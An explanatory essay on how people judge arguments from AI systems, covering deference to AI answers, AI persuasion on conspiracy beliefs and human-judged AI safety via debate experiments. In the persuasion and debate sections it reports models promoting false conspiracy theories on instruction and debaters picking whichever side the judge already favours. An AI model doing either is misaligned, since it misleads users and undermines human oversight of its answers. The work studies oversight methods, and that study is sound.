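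A third possibility is that people reject an argument because of their values. One of Taber and Lodge's arguments against gun control was that handgun accidents had killed fewer than 15 children under the age of six, a tiny share of accidental deaths among young children. Kim observes that a supporter of gun control might reject this argument because they care more about those children than about the right to bear arms. They could do so without wanting to defend their side or believing the figure was wrong.

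Researchers can measure wishes and beliefs separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy, some without knowing its result. Both belief and support contributed to biased judgments. But people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works, so the two answers may not reflect separate causes.

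Kim instead used random assignment to change how people felt about the parties. In an online experiment with 4,506 participants, mostly Democrats and Republicans, some partisans wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, and others wrote about why they preferred their party and disliked the other. Most participants then read a message arguing that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, was either slowing or speeding up the growth of health costs. Some versions of the message added insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic". Kim chose costs because both parties' supporters considered them about equally important, which makes a difference in values a less likely explanation.

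| Average shift in attitude towards the message | Congenial message | Uncongenial message |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with own party, civil message | 4 points | 6 points |
| Primed against the other party, insulting message, or both | 7 points | 3 points |

In the calmer condition, the two parties' supporters moved by similar amounts, close to what Kim's simulation of unbiased Bayesians predicted. In the hostile conditions, the messages left them about 5 points further apart on average. Because assignment to conditions was random, the groups should have had similar prior beliefs and values, so these cannot explain the difference.

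A reader may reasonably trust an abusive writer less, so the effect of the insults may not be due to motive alone. The writing task is a better test of motive because it had an effect even when the message was civil. After reading a civil message in favour of the law, Republicans who had written about their own party's faults moved 6 points towards its position, whereas those who had written about why they disliked Democrats did not move. The task may have reminded people of reasons to distrust the other side's claims, but it is still the best evidence among these studies that motives affect how people respond to arguments. Kim measured attitudes and beliefs, not ratings of the messages, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the usual gap in ratings is due to motive.

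### When a reasonable verdict is no help

Hutmacher and colleagues note that biased evaluation may be a problem for society even if it is rational for each person, because people who read the same evidence differently will find it hard to settle anything by argument. A similar problem arises when someone consults a judge to learn something new.

Suppose a hospital committee is 90 per cent sure that a treatment works, and asks an outside reviewer to read an argument that it doesn't work. The reviewer knows the same published trials and also starts at 90 per cent. As in the earlier example, the reviewer distrusts the source but still moves to 75 per cent, and reports that figure. If the committee treats the report as fresh evidence, it will multiply its own odds of 9 to 1 by the reviewer's odds of 3 to 1 and get 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. The committee will then be more confident in the treatment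 because of an argument against it, although the reviewer did nothing wrong.

The committee needed to know that the argument should move it by a factor of three. It could have learned this by asking the reviewer for a numerical estimate before and after reading the argument. A "yes" or "no" would have been useless, because the reviewer already believed that the treatment works and would say so after reading an argument on either side.

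A judge's prior belief is useful when it rests on knowledge that the person asking lacks, as the oncologist's does. But developers who ask people to judge AI systems' arguments usually want to know which arguments are sound. If the judges report what they already believed, the developers learn the judges' opinions instead, and may mistake a widely shared error for independent confirmation.

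## What happens when a single AI system argues its case to a person?

People who read an argument from an AI system usually have an opinion about how often the system is right, as well as about the question itself. Before they look at the reasoning, their trust in the system can already determine whether they accept its answer. Suppose a person has no idea which of two answers is correct, but knows that a model gets three quarters of such questions right. Once they learn the model's answer, they should be 75 per cent sure of it, even before reading its explanation.

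A judge who knows that a model is right 75 per cent of the time starts out favouring its answer. To bring the odds back to even, the judge would need evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if the answer is wrong as if it is right. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the evidence would have to be 19 times as likely. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but a sensible judge needs stronger evidence to reject each one.

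Trusting a model as much as its record warrants is not automation bias, but it can make the judge useless as a check. A judge who always agrees with a model is right as often as the model is. To do better than a model that is right 75 per cent of the time, the judge must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, because the model gives three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

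### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people could do better than just agreeing with the AI. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For one question, they had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in whether they used the word *klaku* or *krixa*.

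Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4 and revised their probabilities. The experimenters had told them that these answers were correct most of the time but not always, and the actual rate was 75 per cent. Participants then spent about 20 minutes looking for the right answer online, without AI tools, and gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what *klaku* means.

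This arrangement is a form of open consultancy, in which one AI system argues for the answer it has chosen. A judge who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75 per cent here, compared with 50 per cent in consultancy experiments that make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. The participants scored 74 per cent without the AI-written guidance and 73 per cent with it.

On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Someone who looks for a contradiction and finds none has some reason to be more confident, even if the answer is in fact wrong, but average confidence across all wrong answers should not rise. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 40 per cent of wrong answers and, misleadingly, for 5 per cent of right ones. A judge who is 75 per cent confident at first should go up to 83 per cent after finding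 nothing and down to 27 per cent after finding a contradiction. The judge's average confidence in wrong answers would then fall to about 60 per cent.

Some participants' accounts suggest that they took a lack of contradiction as strong support. One who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another could not follow the legal material and sided with the AI because it was usually right. The online material on these particular questions may also have been misleading. GPT-4 got only 12 of the 48 wrong, and whatever misled the model may have misled people too.

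The participants had some ability to tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. Between their first and last ratings, the odds they gave to its answer grew by a factor about twice as large when the answer was right as when it was wrong. But this ability was too weak for them to overcome their trust in GPT-4 and improve on its score.

The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), also describes ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73 per cent, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, though ten people are too few to establish this.

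### Why the AI's guidance did not help

Specialists reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. They judged only 39 per cent of its suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, and only 55 per cent of those it had marked as high priority. Every set contained at least one useful question, but participants had no easy way to tell which it was, and many of the questions would have taken a long time to research. A model that gets a problem wrong may also be poor at identifying which parts of its answer need checking.

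The guidance did not change how far participants moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers, but it made them move less towards its right ones. Among the first 67 participants, those with the guidance did slightly worse than the others, at 72 per cent against 74. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have added to their mental load or led them to follow instructions mechanically. The remaining 39 participants had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Among them the disadvantage disappeared, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose after research.

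Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, in the broad sense that includes how people interpret evidence. Automation bias could also have produced it. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give some participants the same answers but say a person wrote them.

### Seeing arguments for both answers

In an earlier experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on the same subjects after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When asked directly, the model answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants could also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This group was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the other group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the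 model's 75 per cent.

Seeing both arguments clearly reduced deference to the model. After the conversation, the odds participants gave to the model's answer had grown about threefold among those who saw both arguments and fivefold among those who did not. Those who saw both were also more accurate on questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. However, the group without the arguments did better on a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are, because they were more confident in a model that was usually right.

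Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed that it had contradicted itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or did both. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model whose errors were consistent, or one that was deliberately hiding something.

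### When people and a model beat either alone

A well-known experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had given a more hopeful result. People who talked to a model while answering difficult questions did better than people or the model alone, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages for correct answers and 5.6 for wrong ones. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8 messages.

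People may therefore have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. Suppose someone knows 40 per cent of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, for a score of 55 per cent. A model gets 65 per cent right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person asks the model only when stuck, the two will score 79 per cent together, even though the person has judged no arguments. The pair does no better than the model alone when the model knows everything the person does. If the model scores 95 per cent and all its errors are on questions the person cannot answer, the pair will also score 95 per cent, because the person will catch none of the errors.

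The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors, so the extra messages may have done no harm. On a second test, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Few people could have known those answers beforehand, so something other than prior knowledge must explain why they and the model did better together on that test.

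### Deference in newer experiments

Recchia and colleagues used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models are far more capable, so the study's exact accuracy figures are out of date, but newer experiments also show people deferring to wrong answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave found that faulty AI advice lowered accuracy even when people had a reason to be accurate, and that people with more trust in AI deferred more. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that Shaw and Nave's participants accepted 93 per cent of the AI's correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

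Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. They chose questions on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, and let people decline to answer. In one experiment, people declined 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and more than doubled people's confidence. With ten cents at stake on every answer, people consulted the AI a little less and got 17 per cent right, still well below the score of people without it.

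Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But someone who expects an AI system to know about films has a reason to follow its advice, even if the expectation turns out to be false. The experiments show how much harm this expectation can do when a model is unreliable on one type of question, but they don't show that the expectation is unreasonable in general.

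### Arguments about common sense

One might expect people to defer less to a model about everyday life, which they understand at least as well as it does. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with 100 common-sense questions. One asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was a bedroom. For each question, people rated the plausibility of the correct answer and a wrong one from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some saw an argument by the model GPT-4o for the answer being rated, some saw one against it, and some saw both. The argument against the bedroom was that people often share bedrooms.

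| Average plausibility | Social situations, correct answer | Social situations, wrong answer | General knowledge, correct answer | General knowledge, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour of an answer made it seem more plausible when it was wrong but less plausible when it was correct. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers conclude that it is only plausible.

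Every kind of argument also brought the ratings of correct and wrong answers closer together. Without an argument, the gap was about 1.8 points for social situations and 1.9 for general knowledge. With an argument in favour, it was about 1.0 for both. Showing both arguments did not restore the gap. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study that used the same scale, so some of the change may reflect differences between the groups of raters.

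The arguments contained no new facts about the situation, only circumstances that might apply. People who could tell good answers from bad ones without help became worse at it after reading the arguments. Arguments for both sides may therefore help people who would otherwise defer to a model on an unfamiliar subject, but confuse people who already know the answer.

### Arguing against firmly held beliefs

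When a person has a firm opinion, their trust in the machine and their belief about the subject can have opposite effects on how they judge its argument. The best-known experiments of this kind concern conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had 2,193 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A model then argued against it, in most cases over several rounds of conversation.

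In the first experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale after a standard conversation with GPT-4. In the second, which used GPT-5.2, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic. Among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world, conversations that used evidence lowered belief by 8 points on average. But only 17 per cent of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it in the first experiment, and 23 per cent in the second.

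Costello and colleagues varied the conversation to find out why it worked. Belief fell by 9 points even when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 12 when they called the exchange a debate. A single tailored message also reduced it by 12 points. But when they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 4 points. Across three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with about 2 more points of belief change, but people with low trust still changed their beliefs by about 11 points more than those who had discussed something else.

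These people can't have been simply deferring to the AI, since it had much less effect when it gave no evidence. The result also counts against the idea that people with strong beliefs ignore arguments against them. Velez and Liu's tailored arguments had hardly changed people's views on issues they cared about, but those participants were almost completely certain, and a political value may be harder to refute than a claim about what happened.

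Labeling a chatbot as an AI can even make it less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot, and some were told that it was a person. Belief fell by 7 points among those who knew it was an AI and by 13 among those who thought it was human. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral. However, the study left out 87 people who suspected that their supposed human partner was a machine, which may have made the groups less comparable. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of conspiracy theories in general, found that the label made no difference.

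DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, used random assignment to vary people's trust in the model. Each of the 2,144 American participants talked with a version of ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. A warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the change in belief by 28 per cent, so distrust weakened the correction but did not block it. People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, much as disconfirmation bias would predict.

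### Arguing for false beliefs

In the experiments so far on firm beliefs, the model argued for a well-supported conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how far average belief moved on a 100-point scale.

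| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow its instructions to promote the theories and argued against them, which lowered belief by 14 points. For the other models, the direction of the argument mattered much more than whether its conclusion was true. Participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them when they came from the two versions of GPT-4o that had no instruction to be accurate. The truth had some advantage in producing large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants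 moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one.

Checking individual claims would not have solved the problem, because even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11 or 12 points. A model can select true but suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. The instruction to be accurate helped partly because it led the model to abandon its assigned side in about 15 per cent of conversations.

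When a person hears from only one AI system, yielding to bad arguments looks like a more serious danger than resisting good ones. Strong believers resisted good arguments only in part, and distrust of the machine reduced the effect of a correction by about a quarter. People without a settled view moved about as far towards false conclusions as towards true ones. They are also the people most likely to consult an AI system, and people judging its work will often lack a settled view too.

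Making people more or less trusting of AI would probably replace one danger with the other. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions. In this respect, trust resembles a lenient response criterion.

Correcting the false claims worked much better. In the first experiment, people who had heard arguments for a theory then learned that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the experimenters knew which side was wrong and told the participants. Someone who consults an AI system on an open question has nobody to tell them when its claims need correcting.

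## Does a debate between two AI systems correct a judge's prior belief?

In an AI debate, the second system wins only if the judge rejects the first system's answer, so it has a reason to correct the first one's false claims. In two recent experiments with human judges who already had an opinion, debate made the judges more accurate on average, but most of those who started with a wrong answer still gave it at the end. Final accuracy was 58 per cent in one experiment and 70 per cent in the other, on questions where random guessing would score 50 per cent.

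### Why debate might work, and why it might not

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. The systems take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards a system only for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both systems do best by telling the truth, even on subjects they understand far better than the judge.

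"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first system then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could feel sure at every stage and still be wrong at some of them. The debate therefore continues until one system no longer expects to change the judge's mind, whether or not the judge feels certain.

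A mathematical example, adapted from theirs, shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose one system claims there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them. But the system must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 80,000, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong half, the first system splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and so on. After about twenty steps they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

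Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the debaters play perfectly and the judge can reliably do short calculations, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves. A judge who only checks one system's answer and its justification can settle problems in NP, which most computer scientists think is a much smaller class.

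The proof assumes that the judge gets the last step right, but Irving and colleagues noted that belief bias might prevent people from doing so. If one system opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other system has to talk the judge out of it, and its argument may depend on a premise that both systems accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues thought that debate would work with judges above some level of ability, but did not know whether people reach that level.

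Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who will reconsider once someone points out the bias could reach better answers with debate than alone. But a judge who welcomes bad evidence for a favoured view and ignores objections to it would reward debaters for supplying more bad evidence, so training would make the problem worse. Irving and Askell expected a threshold of ability between these two outcomes, but called this only an intuition and asked psychologists to test it.

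In one of a few informal debates between people, the question was whether two classes of mathematical problems are probably equal. The judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could easily have cleared this up but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, the judge was allowed to ask questions. A judge's prior belief can cause the same difficulty, because a debater who doesn't know about it may spend the debate answering a different objection.

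Early experiments with human judges mostly did not test whether debate corrects prior beliefs, because the judge typically answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recount that short debates of this kind failed to help judges in 2022, when the debaters could not show them enough of the text. Later, however, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate beat consultancy, and human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy in a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues.

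Most of these experimenters did not measure judges' prior beliefs, probably because judges have none about a story they haven't read. Irving and Askell had advised choosing questions whose answers the judge does not know, and had made testing for known biases optional. People do have strong beliefs about subjects such as politics, but questions on those subjects often have no agreed right answer, so an experimenter cannot tell whether a judge has improved.

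### Judges with firm views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as their topic because people disagree strongly about it and many of the facts are settled. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

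The judges had to say whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, or that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of argument with the model GPT-4o, and then answered again. Two copies of the model argued in each debate. Each consultancy had only one copy, and the experimenters picked its side at random. The model could cite misinformation as well as reliable sources, and the judges could ask it questions but could not open the sources.

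| Percentage correct | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies. In their summary, Rahman and colleagues credit debate with 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. These figures are the differences between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy, not the gains from debate itself, which were about 7 points for both groups. The mainstream figure is larger because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptical judges' accuracy by 5 points. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics is not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues give its p-value as 0.2 in their text and as less than 0.01 in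 a caption, but there were far too few sessions for the second value to be right.

Selection and practice also weaken the comparison with consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the experimenters then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore better than average and had already practiced on the same subject for several sessions, which could account for some of debate's 10-point overall advantage. This matters less for the 7-point gain within the debates, although less thoughtful judges might have gained less.

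A judge's general outlook also had little to do with whether their first answers were right. Mainstream judges got about 64 per cent of them right, and sceptics about 61. Someone who trusts masks, for example, may wrongly reject the claim that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. The experiment shows that debate can help people with strong views on a subject, but most of the errors it corrected were probably not part of those views.

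### Stubbornness and deference

The consultancies show how judges react to an argument against their own answer when nobody defends that answer. The next table gives the share of sessions in which the judge ended up agreeing with the consultant.

| Judge ended on the consultant's side | Consultant right | Consultant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant agreed with the judge's first answer | 90% | 81% |
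| Consultant disagreed with it | 75% | 51% |

Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but the judges usually switched when the consultant disagreed with them. They did so in 75 per cent of cases if the consultant was right, 51 per cent if it was wrong, and 60 per cent overall.

Prior belief still made a clear difference. When judges had agreed with the consultant's side from the start, they accepted it in 86 per cent of sessions. This is the familiar pattern of a more lenient response criterion for arguments people already agree with. When the consultant disagreed with them, judges had some ability to tell whether the consultant was right, with a d' of about 0.65, close to the average for syllogisms in the meta-analysis by Trippas and colleagues.

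Deferring to consultants hurt judges more than sticking to their own first answers did. Consultants who disagreed with a judge were wrong in 140 cases and right in 83, because the judges' first answers were right more often than not. Judges changed 71 right answers to wrong ones and 62 wrong answers to right ones. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants deferred to a model that was usually right. Here the experimenters chose each consultant's side at random, so the side a consultant argued for was no evidence of which answer was right.

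Mainstream judges abandoned 61 per cent of their right answers when a consultant argued against them, compared with 39 per cent for sceptics. Perhaps people who accept the scientific consensus are more willing to believe a fluent adviser who cites sources. Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the evidence that the two groups responded differently to debate and consultancy is weak (p = 0.13).

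### Judges with weaker beliefs about technology

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know only vaguely, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first picked one of two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. Participants then chose between two more specific claims. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other, which is false, was that the country funded research into such flights and later decided they were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed should prefer the false claim. Participants' general and specific answers matched about two thirds of the time.

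Participants either read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 or, in the consultancy group, questioned a single copy that argued for one answer. Each person took part in only one session, so no one had practice from earlier ones. The experimenters wanted about equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs, so that they could see whether debate misled people as well as whether it corrected them. The debate group had 47 people with the correct belief and 45 with the incorrect one, while the consultancy group had 48 and 32.

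A third group read a debate on one specific question and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, after reading about American policy in the 1970s, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This tested whether people had changed their general belief or had only learned the answer to one question.

| | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
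|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

Accuracy rose by a statistically significant 16 points after debate but did not rise after consultancy. People with the incorrect general belief improved most, from 20 to 44 per cent, though this was still worse than guessing. Those with the correct belief rose from 62 to 70 per cent.

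The gain probably overstates the effect of debate. This group happened to start at 41 per cent, well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues also had two other groups read debates and answer alone before joining a discussion. Accuracy in those groups rose by 11 and 4 points, and neither increase was significant. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent, a gain of about 10 points, which is closer to the 7 points in the COVID-19 experiment.

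The final score of 58 per cent is also uncertain. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the score is consistent with guessing. The evidence for a gain is stronger, because 19 judges changed from a wrong answer to a right one and only 4 did the reverse.

It is unclear whether the benefit carried over to related questions. Carro and colleagues suggest that it did, since people who answered a related question ended with 58 per cent accuracy, almost the same as those who answered the question they had read about. But the difference between the two groups could plausibly have been as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, and 58 per cent was again not significantly better than chance. Accuracy rose from 31 to 48 per cent among people who started with the wrong general belief and fell from 73 to 71 per cent among those who started with the right one.

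More confident answers were more likely to be correct. Among people who had read a debate, pooled with some of those who also took part in discussions, 61 per cent of all answers were correct, compared with 74 per cent of answers given with at least 75 per cent confidence. When Carro and colleagues raised the cut-off to 85 per cent, accuracy rose only to 75 per cent, and just 28 per cent of the answers remained. A developer could therefore get more accurate verdicts by discarding less confident answers, but a quarter of the most confident ones would still be wrong.

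After consultancy, judges' confidence rose by 16 points while their accuracy slipped. Rahman and colleagues found a similar result in the COVID-19 experiment using the Brier score, the average squared distance between a judge's stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.27 to 0.23, whereas consultancy worsened it from 0.27 to 0.34, which is worse than they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent.

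### Correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

The two experiments are similar in an important way that average accuracy does not show. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both published percentages that let us calculate what happened to the judges' right and wrong first answers.

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
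| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Technology, debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Technology, consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

Judges corrected their wrong answers about as often after a consultancy, in which one AI system argues alone, as after a debate between two. They did better after debates because they abandoned far fewer right answers. On this evidence, adding a second AI system does more to preserve judges' true beliefs than to correct their false ones.

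A debate always includes someone who argues for what the judge already believes, whereas a judge who is wrong and hears a single consultant has an even chance of hearing only the case against the mistake. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who started with a wrong answer changed their minds 75 per cent of the time when the consultant disagreed with them, 19 per cent when the consultant agreed, and 45 per cent in debates. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 51 per cent of the time when the consultant disagreed, 10 per cent when the consultant agreed, and 15 per cent in debates. Debate was therefore close to the better consultant result for right answers but only about midway for wrong ones, which suggests that the truth had some advantage when judges heard both sides.

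Judges who were more confident in a wrong answer were less likely to change it. Among judges in the COVID-19 debates who started with a wrong answer, those with confidence below 40 changed it in 62 per cent of debates, those between 40 and 70 in half, and those above 70 in a third. The first group had only about 13 sessions, but the pattern is what one would expect if belief bias limits the effect of debate. Carro and colleagues also found slightly larger gains among people who were less sure at the start, although the difference was not significant.

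Signal detection theory can separate judges' ability to weigh a debate from their attachment to their first answers, if we treat each first answer as a claim that the judge later accepts or rejects. The measure d' then shows how well judges distinguished their right first answers from their wrong ones. After debate, COVID-19 judges kept 85 per cent of their right first answers and 55 per cent of their wrong ones, a d' of about 0.9. Technology judges kept 89 and 65 per cent, also a d' of about 0.9. After consultancy, d' was about 0.4 for COVID-19 judges and about zero for technology judges.

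With a d' of 0.9, a judge who gave no extra weight to the first answer would be right about 67 per cent of the time. The COVID-19 judges did a little better, at 70 per cent, because they leaned towards their first answers, which were usually right. The technology judges also leaned towards their first answers, but these were usually wrong, and they scored 58 per cent. These are rough estimates that pool people with different habits, and the technology figures come from only 92 judges. Still, they suggest that much of the difference in final accuracy came from what the judges believed beforehand. They also show why telling judges to ignore their prior beliefs would be risky, since this would have helped the technology judges but slightly harmed the COVID-19 judges.

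The experiments differ enough that their agreement is meaningful. In one, judges held firm views on a heated subject, took part repeatedly, and could question the debaters. In the other, judges held vague beliefs, took part in a single session, and read a finished transcript. The debaters were GPT-4o in the first and the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 in the second, but the newer model's debates did not produce better final verdicts. Because the questions differed between the experiments, this doesn't show that stronger debaters fail to help.

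Neither result is close to reliable. If a developer had used these verdicts to train the debaters, the system arguing for the false answer would have won 30 per cent of the COVID-19 debates and 42 per cent of the technology ones. Consultancies did worse, with wrong verdicts in 40 and 51 per cent of cases respectively. Noisy verdicts can still be useful in training if the errors are random, but a system could learn to predict errors that follow the judges' prior beliefs.

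### Debaters who know what the judge believes

When judges started with the wrong answer, the system defending that answer won 55 per cent of the COVID-19 debates and 65 per cent of the technology debates. The systems in both experiments had to argue for opposite sides and had no information about the judge's view beforehand. A system that had this information and could choose its side would often have had a better chance of winning by defending the judge's view.

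When AI systems can choose which side to argue, they often seem to pick the one the judge already favors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They kept 145 questions on which every model gave stable answers. Then they told each model that it had to convince a judge, described a judge who would probably disagree with its earlier answer, and let it choose which side to argue. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely changed their position when they had no description of the judge.

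The models had instructions to persuade, so taking the popular side was a reasonable way to follow them. It does not show that they had changed their view or meant to deceive anyone. But debate relies on disagreement, and if both debaters pick the answer the judge already believes, the judge will hear no objection to it. Irving and colleagues' original proposal lets debaters give the same answer, in the hope that a system could always win by exposing a false one. The experiments with human judges suggest that exposing a false answer would not reliably win when the judge already believes it. Assigning the debaters opposite sides guarantees an objection, but it requires one of them to argue for something false.

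In the 2025 experiment, an AI judge found the models more persuasive when they argued for their own earlier answers than when they argued against them, which fits the idea that sincere arguments have an advantage. But another model, which compared individual arguments, preferred the insincere ones and rated them clearer and more relevant. No people judged these debates, and the questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the advantage would help a human judge find the truth.

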